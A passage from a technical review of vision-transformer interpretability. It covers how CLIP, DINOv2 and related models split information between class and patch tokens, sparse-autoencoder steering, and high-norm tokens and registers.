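where $d_{ij}$ is 1 if their labels differ and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ is set to 1. If $D_{ij}$ is the cheapest path between two patches, TraceCLIP multiplies their query-query attention by a factor that shrinks as $D_{ij}$ grows, and rescales the weights to add up to one. Two similar-looking patches on opposite sides of a confident boundary therefore exchange less.

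In ablations on ViT-B/16, reading value vectors directly gives an average mIoU of 26.3. Averaging them with query-query attention, which pools similar patches, raises this to 37.5, and adding the path-based contribution factor raises it to 39.8. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the pooling, and contributions add 2.3 points.

Last-block contributions score 25.6 when used directly as a readout for segmentation, slightly below value vectors, even though they were five times as accurate in the box test. Part of the reason may be that segmentation labels each patch separately. The length of a patch's vector doesn't affect which label scores highest, so well-attended patches can't outweigh the others as they do in a box average. Liu and colleagues don't test this explanation. For now, contributions look like the best of these vectors for tracing which object content reaches the class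 token, but they have no advantage for labelling every patch.

### Location and class in patch states

The segmentation results come from CLIP's own text comparison. More general tests of patch states in supervised ViTs have found both local content and information about the whole image.

In 2021, Raghu and colleagues tested whether patch tokens hold local content, mainly in ViTs trained on JFT-300M, a large set of labelled images. They used CKA to compare individual tokens from the final block with the raw pixels of each patch in the image. Tokens from the interior were most similar to their own patch, while tokens from the edge also resembled other patches along the edge. CKA subtracts the average over images, so a position embedding, which is the same for every image, can't produce this match just by remaining in the stream.

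The match was much weaker in a ViT that averages its final patch tokens. Its loss reaches every final patch vector through the average, which pushes each one towards describing the whole image. Consistent with this, probes on a single patch token from that model's last layers classified images about as well as probes on all the tokens pooled together, whereas probes on single patch tokens in the class-token model did poorly.

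Raghu and colleagues also measured which input pixels a patch's vector depends on most. After the residual connection, the vector depended strongly on its own patch. The attention layer's output, before the residual was added, depended on that patch far less. The residual connection therefore ties a patch stream to its place in these models. In CLIP, the same connection makes the patch harder to match with text, so a vector can preserve what its own patch looks like and still be poor for naming the object there.

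Vilas and colleagues looked for class information in patch states by applying a supervised model's final classifier to them. In ViT-B/32, they used outlines of the labelled objects to separate object patches from background patches. In the last block, the classifier ranked the correct class first for 72% of object patches and 56% of background patches. Object patches also reached high scores in earlier blocks than background patches did.

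Much of this class information must come from elsewhere in the image. When Vilas and colleagues removed all attention from each patch to the other patches, the share of patch tokens whose top-ranked class was correct fell from 61% to 0.12%, about chance for 1,000 classes. They also deleted the object's patches from the input, and the correct class still ranked first in the remaining background patches 39% of the time, presumably because some backgrounds usually go with certain objects. Reading a class from a patch token is therefore weak evidence that the object is in that patch.

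These figures seem to conflict with the poor results that Raghu and colleagues got from single patch tokens, but Raghu and colleagues trained new probes, whereas Vilas and colleagues used each model's own classifier, and the models had different training data. A patch state can also resemble its own pixels overall and still encode the image's class in one or a few directions. Some patch tokens lose their local content, in both CLIP and supervised models, so an average over all patches hides large differences between them.

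### Patch tokens in multimodal language models

Multimodal language models, which take image vectors as input alongside words, provide the strongest evidence that CLIP's patch states hold more information than its class token gives. Several use CLIP's image network with its weights frozen. A small trained network, called a connector, turns the patch vectors into inputs for the language model, so the patch vectors don't need to match CLIP's text vectors.

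Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, compared CLIP's ViT-L/14 with LLaVA-1.5, a model that takes as input 576 patch tokens from the same frozen network. One of their benchmarks, What'sUp, contains pairs of photographs of the same two household objects in different arrangements, such as a mug to the left or to the right of a plate. A model must choose between two captions for each photograph and gets credit for a pair only if both choices are right, so random guessing scores 25%.

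On one set of left-right pairs, CLIP got 1.9% of pairs right and LLaVA-1.5 got 93.2%. CLIP chose the right caption for 49% of single photographs. Combined with its 1.9% pair score, this implies that it chose the same caption for both photographs in about 94% of pairs. CLIP's scores on this task hardly depend on which object is on which side.

LLaVA-1.5 differs from CLIP in many ways, so Li and colleagues tested these differences one at a time. Fine-tuning CLIP on LLaVA-1.5's training data while keeping its image network frozen left the score at 1.9%. They then trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 that receives only CLIP's class token. It got 8.7% of the pairs right, compared with 68.9% for a version trained the same way with patch tokens. The class-token version is at a disadvantage because it has one input vector instead of 576. But one vector can easily encode a left-right distinction, so the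 class token probably doesn't hold it in a form that the language model can learn to use.

Access to the patch tokens isn't enough either. Li and colleagues added a small trained layer to CLIP that compares projected patch tokens with text and averages them. This raised the pair score from 1.9% to 9.7%. Adding each patch's position raised it to 22.3%, still slightly below guessing.

Knowing the question before summarising the image helped far more. Li and colleagues converted LLaVA-1.5 into a model that, like CLIP, produces one vector per image and compares it with captions by cosine similarity. The model got 95.1% of the pairs right when the prompt asked whether one object was to the left or right of the other, and none when the prompt only asked it to represent the image. They conclude that the question changes how much weight each patch token gets. CLIP must compress the patches into a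 single vector before any text is available, so the class token's attention weights are the same whatever caption follows.

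## How the two kinds of token use different directions

CLIP's class token and patch tokens share weights, but the same matrix or scale can affect one kind of token strongly and the other only a little if the two kinds have their large values in different dimensions. The clearest evidence comes from DINOv2 and DeiT-III, a ViT trained on ImageNet labels. The evidence for CLIP comes from sparse autoencoders and is less direct.

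### How LayerNorm separates the class token from the patches

In 2026, Marouani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the class token and the patch tokens before and after each step of a block. On average across 1,000 images and all blocks of a DINOv2 ViT-L, the attention and MLP layers increased this similarity, while the LayerNorm before attention sharply reduced it.

In plain DINOv2 and in DeiT-III, this LayerNorm pushed the average similarity between the class token and the patches below zero. It left that similarity near zero in two DINOv2 variants with remedies for high-norm tokens. One variant uses registers, and the other uses an attention bias, which adds learned terms to the keys and values of every head. In all these models, the patches stayed similar to one another, though slightly less so. Two random directions in ViT-L's 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine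 about 0.03 away from zero. A similarity near zero therefore means the class token and the patches are about as unrelated as random vectors, and a clearly negative one means they point in partly opposite directions.

LayerNorm applies the same learned scale $\gamma_k$ to dimension $k$ of every token. If we leave out its mean subtraction and its shift $\beta$, the cosine between two normalised vectors $x$ and $y$ is

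$$\cos = \frac{\sum_k \gamma_k^2\,x_k y_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k \gamma_k^2 x_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k \gamma_k^2 y_k^2}}$$

A dimension where both vectors have the same sign adds to the numerator. A small $\gamma_k$ in that dimension reduces its influence.

Suppose the class token is (6, −1), patch A is (3, 4) and patch B is (2, 4). The class token's largest value is in the first dimension, while each patch's is in the second. The table shows the cosines between these vectors before and after multiplying the first dimension by 0.5 or 0.25.

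| Pair | No scaling | Scales (0.5, 1) | Scales (0.25, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token and patch A | 0.46 | 0.04 | −0.39 |
| Class token and patch B | 0.29 | −0.08 | −0.45 |
| Patch A and patch B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first dimension made the class token look similar to the patches because all three vectors are positive there. Shrinking it gives more weight to the second dimension, where the class token and the patches have opposite signs. LayerNorm applies the same two scales to all three vectors, so it can separate the class token from the patches without a rule that identifies the class token.

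Marouani and colleagues plotted the dimensions with the largest values for class and patch tokens in an early, a middle and a late block of a DINOv2 ViT-L with attention bias. Some dimensions were large for only one kind of token, and the two kinds shared fewer of them in deeper blocks. The plot shows the five patches with the largest values in those dimensions, so it may exaggerate how consistently patches use them.

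The separation was strongest in the first blocks and near the end of the network. The suggested explanation is that it matters early because the class token starts as a learned vector quite unlike a patch, and late because the tokens are close to where their training losses are applied.

After LayerNorm, each head multiplies the vectors by $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. If the class token had non-zero values only in some dimensions and the patches only in others, $W_Q$ would act as two smaller matrices, with some columns determining the class token's query and the other columns determining the patches' queries. In real models, the dimensions overlap, so the same weights still have to suit both kinds of token.

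### Training with separate weights

Marouani and colleagues tested whether this competition does harm by training new DINOv2 ViT-L models in which some layers had separate weights for the class token and the patches. The tokens still exchanged information through attention. All the new models used attention bias.

The smallest change gave class and patch tokens separate normalization weights in every block and left all other weights shared, which added 0.05% to the number of parameters. In DINOv2, these normalization weights include those of LayerScale, which multiplies each coordinate of a layer's output by a learned number. CLIP's blocks don't have LayerScale. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of a linear probe on the class token, and the average mIoU of linear probes on patch tokens for three segmentation datasets.

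| Separate weights | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 64.5 |
| Normalization | 85.1 | 65.6 |
| Normalization, and early query, key and value matrices | 85.2 | 66.6 |
| Normalization, and early MLPs | 85.1 | 65.2 |
| Early query, key and value matrices only | 85.4 | 64.7 |

Separate query, key and value matrices in the early blocks (the first third) add only 0.2 points on their own, but a full point when the normalization weights are also separate. Model size doesn't explain the gains, since the best version adds only 8% more parameters, while separate MLPs add 22% and give lower segmentation scores than separate normalization alone.

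Separating more layers doesn't necessarily help. When normalization was separate throughout the network and all other layers were separate in the second half, the segmentation score fell back to 64.5. Separating those other layers in the first half instead gave 65.7, almost the same as separate normalization alone.

Keeping the class token separate from the patches until the end also lowered performance. In CaiT, the patches go through all the ordinary blocks first, and then two extra layers collect their information into a class token. When trained with DINOv2's method and without attention bias, CaiT scored 84.0% on ImageNet and 43.5 on the segmentation dataset ADE20K, while the standard design scored 85.3% and 45.7. The gaps were smaller with attention bias. DINOv2 therefore seems to benefit from separate processing only if the two kinds of token continue to interact.

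These experiments support the idea that the two roles interfere in DINOv2, mainly harming the patch vectors. The class token's accuracy fell slightly with separate weights. Separate weights also improved segmentation in models with registers, where the best version raised the ADE20K score from 45.6 to 47.5, so they provide a benefit that registers don't.

We don't know whether CLIP would benefit from separate weights, because Marouani and colleagues neither measured its LayerNorms nor retrained it. They retrained two other kinds of model, of which DeiT-III is closer to CLIP because it also has no loss on its patch tokens. Separate weights raised a DeiT-III ViT-B's score on the segmentation dataset PASCAL VOC from 48.9 to 50.7, but didn't help a ViT-L. In both sizes, the VOC score peaked midway through training and then fell, which they attribute to the missing patch loss.

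### Counting active features in CLIP

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of token by counting sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. They trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of CLIP ViT-B/32, which divides an image into 49 patches. Each SAE had a dictionary of 49,152 directions, 64 times the dimension of the residual stream. Each direction is a feature, and it is active on a token if its coefficient for that token is not zero.

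Patch tokens had about 300 to 700 active features, with more near the centre of the image. The class token had few active features in early layers and many from around layers 6–7 (counting from 0), roughly the depth at which CLIP's class token also changes where it attends.

These counts depend on how strongly training penalises active features. With penalty $\lambda$, an SAE of the kind used for these counts minimises

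$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_k a_k$$

where $\hat x$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $x$ and the coefficients $a_k$ cannot be negative. If the directions $d_k$ were perpendicular and of length 1, and $b$ were zero, the best coefficients would be

$$a_k = \max\big(0,\; x\cdot d_k - \lambda/2\big)$$

Suppose $\lambda = 4$ and a vector has components of 5, 3 and 1 along three directions. Two components exceed the threshold of 2, so two features are active. A vector half as long in the same direction has components of 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, so only one feature is active.

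The class token's low feature count in early layers may therefore be partly due to its norm, which Joseph and colleagues describe as low in layer 0. The class token also varies little between images at that depth, which may contribute to the low count because an SAE can reconstruct a nearly constant vector with few features.

A table of SAEs trained on MLP outputs, rather than on the residual stream, shows how much the count depends on the penalty. In layer 3, reducing the penalty tenfold raised the class token's count from 7 to 629 and the average over all tokens from 417 to 1,978. The class token's count went from under 2% of the average to about a third of it, although CLIP hadn't changed. From layer 0 to layer 5, the class token's count rose from 3 to 31 with the strong penalty and from 36 to 1,285 with the weak one. Because the count rose with depth under both penalties, that increase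 is more reliable than the count at any one layer.

Joseph and colleagues also trained Top-K SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each vector. Because that number is the same for the class token and the patches, it can't be used to find a difference between them.

The SAE's training data could also explain some of the class token's late increase. Each image supplies 49 patch tokens but only one class token, so class tokens make up at most 2% of the training vectors. A dictionary fitted mostly to patches might need many directions to approximate a class vector that a dictionary fitted to class tokens would capture with a few. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train another SAE on class tokens alone and compare the counts at the same reconstruction error.

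The same caution applies to the comparison with language models. Joseph and colleagues report only 20 to 50 active features per token in GPT-2, but those figures come from SAEs that someone else trained.

### Steering and suppressing features

A count doesn't show whether a feature affects CLIP's output. To test that, Joseph and colleagues set one feature's coefficient to a chosen strength "across all patches" and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. With $P_i(v)$ for the original probability of word $v$ on image $i$, and $\tilde P_i(v)$ for the probability after the change, their steerability score is

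$$S_f = \frac{1}{|\mathcal I|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal I}\sum_v \big(\tilde P_i(v)-P_i(v)\big)^2$$

where $\mathcal I$ is the set of test images. If the original probabilities are spread thinly, a feature that moves all the probability to one word scores about 1. One that divides it equally among ten words scores about 0.1, which is the threshold for calling a feature steerable.

In a sample of 12,000 features from layer 11, the last layer, 1,322 passed this threshold, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to one word. Typically 10–15% of features in the deeper layers were steerable. The sample's scores are for a steering strength of 150, above which increases made no difference. That strength may be far outside a feature's normal range, so a feature may contribute much less on ordinary images than its score suggests.

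Steering a quarter of the layer's SAE features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while steering a quarter of its neurons (here, the 768 coordinates of the stream) reached about 50. The feature sample was 64 times larger, so although the SAE offers more ways to steer the model, its features didn't reach more words per unit than the neurons did.

CLIP discards the patch vectors after the last block, so changing only those vectors at that point can't affect the output. If the layer 11 SAE reads the stream there, as the Top-K SAEs do, the steering must also have changed the class token, even though the description mentions only patches.

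In a second set of experiments, Joseph and colleagues tried to suppress misleading cues by zeroing features that were more active on images with the cue than on images without it. They don't specify which tokens they changed. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond hair can mislead a gender classifier, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 77.78% to 81.11%, with the best results in layers 7 and 8. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 22.43% to 24.61%, with the best result in layer 2.

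Joseph and colleagues conclude that suppression works best in the middle layers, but the evidence for a general rule is weak. The CelebA accuracies are all multiples of 1/180, which suggests that the worst group has 180 photographs. In that case, suppression at the best layers led to six more photographs being classified correctly, and at layer 11 to five more. A looser selection rule, which let accuracy on other groups fall by up to four points, gave larger gains and different best layers, with 86.67% accuracy at layer 9 for CelebA and 36.6% at layer 5 for Waterbirds. Joseph and colleagues suggest that widespread cues such as backgrounds are easier to isolate in early layers, and local cues such as hair in later ones.

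For typographic attacks, they tested only the last layer. Suppressing 495 features there raised accuracy on three test sets from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67%, and from 54% to 79%. It lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points.

Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, changed only the class token and used SAEs trained only on class tokens. Their method strengthens all the features that are active on an image. With $x$ for the class token's vector, it computes

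$$x' = x + \alpha\sum_k a_k d_k \approx x + \alpha\,(x-b)$$

and then rescales $x'$ to the original length of $x$. Because $b$ is close to the average class token, the method exaggerates what distinguishes the image from the average.

On CIFAR-100, CLIP ViT-B/16 has a zero-shot accuracy of 63.96%. Steering the class token at the last layer raised this to 68.08%. Steering it at the last two layers gave 65.72%, and steering it at the last three gave 59.36%, which is worse than no steering. Chatzoudis and colleagues think the changes compound as they pass through later layers.

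The experiment added earlier layers but never steered one of them alone, so it can't show whether an earlier class token is a worse place to intervene or the total change was too large. The second explanation is plausible. In ViT-B/32, the best settings on CIFAR-100 gave an $\alpha$ of about 1.05, which roughly doubles the class token's distance from the average before rescaling. Doing this at three successive layers would be a drastic change.

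The falling accuracy doesn't contradict the middle-layer results from CelebA. Joseph and colleagues removed a few chosen features with SAEs that cover patches, whereas Chatzoudis and colleagues amplified every active feature of the class token.

### What averaging over tokens gains and loses

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) links SAE features across layers to trace a whole classification. It studies a supervised ViT-B/16, CLIP ViT-B/16 and a DINOv2 ViT-B/14 with registers. At each layer, the researchers trained one Top-K SAE on all tokens together, including the registers in DINOv2. They then averaged each feature's activation over all the tokens in an image.

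To find which features in one layer influence a feature in the next, they used gradients to estimate

$$I(u\to d) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial m}{\partial d_j}\,\frac{\partial d_j}{\partial u_i}\,(u_i-u_i')$$

Here $u_i$ is the earlier feature's activation on token $i$, $d_j$ is the later feature's activation on token $j$, $m$ is the score of the class being explained, and $u_i'$ is the earlier feature's median activation. Keeping only the most important features in each layer leaves a small network called a circuit.

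Averaging makes this practical because computing only the sum over token pairs is about 200 times faster than calculating each pair separately. In ViT-B/16, the 197 tokens form 38,809 pairs for every link between two features, and computing the sum takes a few seconds per image. The circuits are also small enough to read. For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the supervised ViT's circuit begins with features for the colour green. Features for round shapes appear by layer 6, and one specific to Granny Smiths appears in layer 9.

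The circuits reproduce much of the models' behaviour. The researchers kept only a circuit's features active and measured how much of the class score remained. Averaged over different circuit sizes, 94.1% remained for the supervised ViT, 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP, compared with about 27–30% for randomly chosen features.

But summing over token pairs hides which pair an effect came from. A link from "green" in one layer to "green" in the next may only mean that the feature stayed in the same patches. The circuit looks the same whether a link to "Granny Smith" involves patches alone or marks the point where information about the apple reached the class token. Positive and negative effects through different pairs can also cancel.

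Averaging activations across tokens hides class-token features in particular. A feature with an activation of 10 on the class token and 0 on every patch averages only 0.05. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* justifies averaging on the grounds that many tokens encode similar features, which is reasonable for neighbouring patches but much less so for the class token. The paper leaves the class token's interactions with other tokens to future work. Its method therefore helps to show which features a model combines, but not how information moves from patch streams to the class stream.

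### Using a probe or SAE on the other kind of token

None of these four studies fitted a probe or SAE on one kind of token and then tested it on the other, but their results give reasons to expect problems with doing so. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the second coordinate is around 4 for patches with fur and around 2 for patches without. A probe trained on patches could use a threshold of 3. If the class token's second coordinate is −0.5 for images with fur and −1 for those without, this probe would never detect fur in the class token.

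In this case, the class token contains the information, even in the same dimension, but the threshold is wrong. A failed transfer therefore doesn't show that the information is missing. Refitting only the threshold on labelled class tokens would show whether the direction still works. If it doesn't, training a new probe would show whether the class token holds the information along another direction.

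The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is a useful first check of whether an SAE fits new data. It is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the original vectors, so a value above 1 means that the SAE does worse than always predicting their average. Chatzoudis and colleagues used FVU to test an SAE on new images, after training it on class tokens from three datasets together and using it to steer CLIP ViT-B/32. FVU was about 0.21 on CIFAR-100 and 0.44 on Tiny-ImageNet, and steering raised accuracy by more than three points on both. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, FVU was 1.93 and steering lowered accuracy by about three points. FVU should also work for checking whether an SAE trained on one type of token fits the other.

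For that purpose, FVU must be calculated separately for each kind of token, around that kind's average. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* instead standardises the inputs, divides the error by the squared length of the vector, and accepts values below 0.15. Suppose a class token has a squared length of 100, with 90 coming from an offset shared by all class tokens and 10 from differences between images. An SAE that reproduces only the offset leaves an error of 10. This scores an acceptable 0.10 on the paper's measure, but the FVU around the class-token average is 1 because the SAE has captured none of the differences between images.

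An SAE can have a low FVU and still change CLIP's output, because a small reconstruction error can fall in a direction that matters for classification. Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the final class token of ViT-B/32 with its reconstruction from an SAE trained on class tokens from the same dataset. Accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet fell from 56.64% to 36.33%. Before using an SAE on another kind of token to explain CLIP's output, researchers should therefore also put its reconstructions back into the model and measure how much the output changes.

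## Patch tokens that stop representing their own patch

In many vision transformers, a few patch tokens lose much of the detail of their own patch and pick up information about the whole image, a role usually associated with the class token. They usually come from patches of plain background, and partway through the network their vectors grow far longer than those of other patch tokens. These high-norm tokens occur in CLIP models, although much of the detailed evidence comes from DINOv2.

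### Where high-norm tokens appear

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, came across these patch tokens because DINOv2 did badly with LOST, a method that finds objects without labels by comparing patch features, while its predecessor, DINO, had done well. DINOv2's class-token attention maps had isolated bright spots in empty parts of the image, and the final vectors of the patches there were about ten times as long as the others.

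In DINOv2's largest model, ViT-g, most patch vectors had a length below 100, but a small separate group was much longer. Darcet and colleagues set a cutoff of 150 by hand, and 2.37% of patch tokens exceeded it. The long vectors began to stand out around layer 15 of 40 and appeared only after a third of training.

Among six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest (Large, Huge and giant) had high-norm tokens. Model size can't fully explain this, because OpenCLIP and DeiT-III had them even in their Base models. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated the measurements in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) and found at least as many high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP's Base model as in its Huge model.

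Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours right after the patch embedding, before any attention. The patches whose tokens later became high-norm were very similar to their neighbours. They interpret this to mean that the model learns to recognize redundant patches and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image, since overwriting them loses little information.

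### What probes read from them

Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on DINOv2-giant to measure how much local content the high-norm tokens keep. A probe that predicted a patch's position in the grid was right for 41.7% of ordinary patch tokens and 22.8% of high-norm ones. A probe that reconstructed the patch's pixels had an error of 18.4 on ordinary tokens and 25.2 on high-norm ones.

"Vision Transformers Need Registers" tests for global content by training a classifier on one random token per image. On a dataset of aircraft types, accuracy was 17.1% with ordinary patch tokens, 79.1% with high-norm tokens and 87.3% with the class token. A patch of plain background can't reveal the type of an aircraft by itself, so attention must have brought that information from elsewhere in the image.

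The gap was much smaller on ImageNet. The table gives ImageNet probe accuracy in percent, with the original result first and the 2026 results from Baxevanakis and colleagues below it.

| Model | Ordinary patch | Longest patches | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-giant, 2023 | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| DINOv2-giant, 2026 | 50.0 | 68.3 | 81.6 |
| OpenCLIP Base | 59.2 | 69.5 | 75.8 |
| DeiT-III Medium | 69.2 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
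| DINOv2-small | 55.6 | 57.0 | 74.8 |

Baxevanakis and colleagues selected the 2% of patch tokens with the largest norms in every model, whether or not those tokens formed a separate group. DINOv2-small has no such group, and its highest-norm tokens were barely better for classification than its other patch tokens. In OpenCLIP Base, the high-norm tokens were ten points better than the others, so DINOv2 is not the only model whose high-norm tokens hold global content.

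The evidence that these tokens lose local content is weaker for OpenCLIP. Pixel reconstruction was clearly worse for its high-norm tokens than for its normal ones (an error of 984, compared with 573). But the position probe found the exact position slightly more often for high-norm tokens (8.2%, compared with 6.8%), although its predictions for them were further off on average. Position is hard to predict from either kind of token in this model.

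### Giving the model registers

If a model overwrites patch tokens because it needs somewhere to store global information, extra tokens should make the overwriting unnecessary. Darcet and colleagues added such tokens, called registers. They trained a DINOv2 ViT-L, an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and a DeiT-III ViT-B from scratch, each with four registers. Registers start from learned vectors, as the class token does, and take part in every attention layer, but the model discards them at the end.

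The high-norm patches disappeared in all three. In DINOv2, the only abnormally long vectors were now registers. In a model with a single register, the global content had moved to that register. A probe on it identified 71.1% of aircraft, close to the 73.3% for high-norm patches in the same kind of model without registers. Accuracy on ordinary patches barely changed, from 15.5% to 14.5%.

Registers helped DINOv2 with tasks that use patch vectors. Its segmentation score on ADE20K rose from 46.6 to 47.9, and its LOST score on one set of photographs rose from 35.3 to 55.4. With registers, OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose only slightly, from 59.9% to 60.1%, and its LOST score fell from 38.8 to 37.1.

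Darcet and colleagues attributed the OpenCLIP result to the vectors they had used as input to LOST. These were the attention layer's value vectors, and in the images they inspected, the high-norm tokens stood out in the keys and queries but not in the values. The value matrix seems to filter out whatever makes these tokens unusual. If so, a high-norm token in CLIP can receive much of the class token's attention and still add little to the class stream, because attention transfers only the values.

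### The neurons that make the norms high

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) looked for the component that creates the long vectors in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16. They measured the length of the longest patch vector after every attention layer and MLP, averaged over 1,000 images. This length jumped at the MLP of layer 6 (counting from 0), and the class token began to attend strongly to single patches just afterwards.

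Fewer than ten neurons in that MLP had consistently large activations at the longest patch. The same neurons were active at the other high-norm patches and almost nowhere else. Jiang and colleagues call them register neurons. To find them automatically, they scored neuron $n$ in layer $l$ by its average activation at high-norm positions:

$$\text{score}(l,n) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{p\in O_i} a_{l,n}(I_i,p)$$

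Here $a_{l,n}(I_i,p)$ is the neuron's activation at patch $p$ of image $I_i$, $O_i$ is the set of patches in that image whose final vectors are longer than 75, and $M$ is the number of images. They kept the ten highest-scoring neurons from layers 0 to 5, because these earlier neurons also drive the ones in layer 6.

Editing the activations of register neurons can move a high-norm token to a different patch. For each neuron, Jiang and colleagues copied its largest activation across the image to a position of their choice and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The token at the chosen position became high-norm and attracted the class token's attention, while the original high-norm tokens became normal. Random neurons had no such effect, even with equally large activations. Register neurons differ in the vector each one adds to the residual stream, which has large entries in the same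 few coordinates.

The chosen position doesn't have to be a patch. Jiang and colleagues appended a token of zeros to the input and moved the activations there, which gives an existing model a register without any training. In OpenCLIP, this left zero-shot ImageNet accuracy at 71.3% for ViT-B/16 and 76.4% for ViT-L/14. The class token's attention maps outlined the main object better (mIoU rose from 34.7 to 40.0), but linear probes for segmentation improved by only 0.1 points.

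In a multimodal language model with a CLIP ViT-L/14 image encoder, moving the activations of 100 neurons left the average score on eight benchmarks unchanged at 46.2. Losing the information in the overwritten patches had apparently done little harm to the language model's performance.

A test on typographic attacks gives more direct evidence that a high-norm token loses its own content. In OpenAI's CLIP, Jiang and colleagues moved the high-norm activations onto the patches that contained the misleading word. The attack's success rate fell from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as when they covered the word (7.6%). Turning a patch into a high-norm token therefore has about the same effect as masking it, at least for written words.

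The same mechanism appears outside CLIP. In DINOv2 ViT-L, the jump came at the MLP of layer 17, with fewer than 25 strongly active neurons. The longest patch vectors in this model shrink again in the last layer. That may explain why Baxevanakis and colleagues, who measured norms at the model's output in their 2026 replication, found patches that received a great deal of attention but whose vectors weren't unusually long.

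### Whether their content depends on the image

The probes suggest that high-norm tokens hold information about the particular image. *SINDER* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion from the directions of these tokens. In 500 images, the high-norm tokens in DINOv2-giant had an average norm of 434, compared with 57.6 for ordinary patches. Within one image, their directions differed by only 3.1° on average. Wang and colleagues also averaged the high-norm tokens in each image, and the directions of these averages differed by 5.5° between images.

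They could even predict the direction without an image. They approximated each block by a matrix $E_l$, pretending that the sequence held only one token so that attention became a fixed linear step, and multiplied the matrices up to layer $i$:

$$G_i = E_i E_{i-1}\cdots E_0$$

Repeated multiplication by matrices tends to pull vectors towards the direction the matrices stretch most. For $G_i$, this direction is its leading left singular vector, which after layer 20 came very close to the observed direction of the high-norm tokens. Wang and colleagues concluded that these tokens contain essentially no local or global information about the input.

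The prediction explains the direction that high-norm tokens share, but not why only a few patches develop high norms, since the same matrices apply to every patch. Neurons that are active on only some patches, like those Jiang and colleagues found, could explain why those patches differ.

Two vectors of length 434 that differ in direction by only 5.5° are still about 42 units apart, nearly three-quarters of the length of an ordinary patch vector. So these tokens may point in nearly the same direction across images and still differ by an amount that would be large for any other patch.

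Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, showed why cosine similarity is misleading here. At the input to the last layer of DINOv2-giant with registers, the highest-norm register had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images. But a few coordinates with enormous values dominated the vector, and therefore the cosine. After the LayerNorm that precedes attention, those coordinates were much smaller relative to the rest.

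Suppose the register is (100, 3, 0) for one image and (100, 0, 3) for another (invented numbers). The cosine between them is 0.9991. If LayerNorm's learned scale multiplies the first coordinate by 0.02 and leaves the others unchanged, the vectors become (2, 3, 0) and (2, 0, 3), and the cosine falls to 0.31. The key and value matrices can then reduce the first coordinate further or remove it.

Most of the measurements are compatible because a linear probe can give no weight to the coordinates that are the same for every image and use the small ones that vary, whereas cosine similarity between whole vectors mostly measures the shared part. Wang and colleagues were right about the main direction, but the tokens can still hold information about the image.

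### Whether the model needs that content

The probes don't establish whether the image-specific part affects the output. The best evidence on CLIP comes from Jiang and colleagues, who set the register neurons' activations to zero in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16. This removed the high-norm tokens without replacing them, and zero-shot ImageNet accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%.

They then gave each attention head one extra key $k'$ and one extra value $v'$, both constant. These were the average key and value of the untrained register over 1,000 images. The head's output for a query $q$ becomes

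$$\frac{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}\,v_j + e^{q\cdot k'/\sqrt d}\,v'}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d} + e^{q\cdot k'/\sqrt d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key. Accuracy returned to 71.3%. The weight on $v'$ can still vary with the query, but $k'$ and $v'$ contain nothing about the image. For zero-shot classification on ImageNet, then, this model needs something in the place of its high-norm tokens, but not what those tokens record about the particular picture.

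A constant can matter this much because attention weights must add up to one. If a head normally puts 0.6 of its weight on a high-norm token with a value near zero, the other tokens share the remaining 0.4. Removing the high-norm token multiplies their weights by 2.5, along with what the head adds to the residual stream. Later layers then receive inputs unlike those in training.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) had already found that CLIP and DINOv2 ViT-L models have a few very large coordinates whose values stay close to their averages across images. The paper set the two largest in CLIP to zero or to their averages, and concluded that they act as fixed biases that the network depends on. It concluded the same about DINOv2's registers after holding all of them at their averages in every layer.

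More recent results on small models are consistent with this. In *How Register Tokens Reshape Information Flow in Vision Transformers*, Parodi set all four registers to zero at the last layer. Classification accuracy fell by 18.9 points in DINOv2 with registers and by 36.6 points in its successor, DINOv3. Replacing the registers with their averages over 5,000 images changed accuracy by only −0.3 and +0.1 points. A large drop after zeroing is therefore weak evidence that a register holds useful information, because zeroing also removes the part that is constant across images.

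Classification accuracy may hold up in these tests because the class token and ordinary patches already hold the same information, and a different task might need what the registers add. *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation* (2025) describes registers as a valuable supplement to the class token. However, Baxevanakis and colleagues found little sign of this on ImageNet, where adding DINOv2's registers to a classifier that already used the class token and the average patch changed accuracy from 85.1% to 84.9% in the Base model and from 86.6% to 86.7% in the Large one. Model size may also matter, since Lappe and Giese find that registers dominate the class token's last attention update in DINOv2-giant.

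### Do high-norm tokens store texture?

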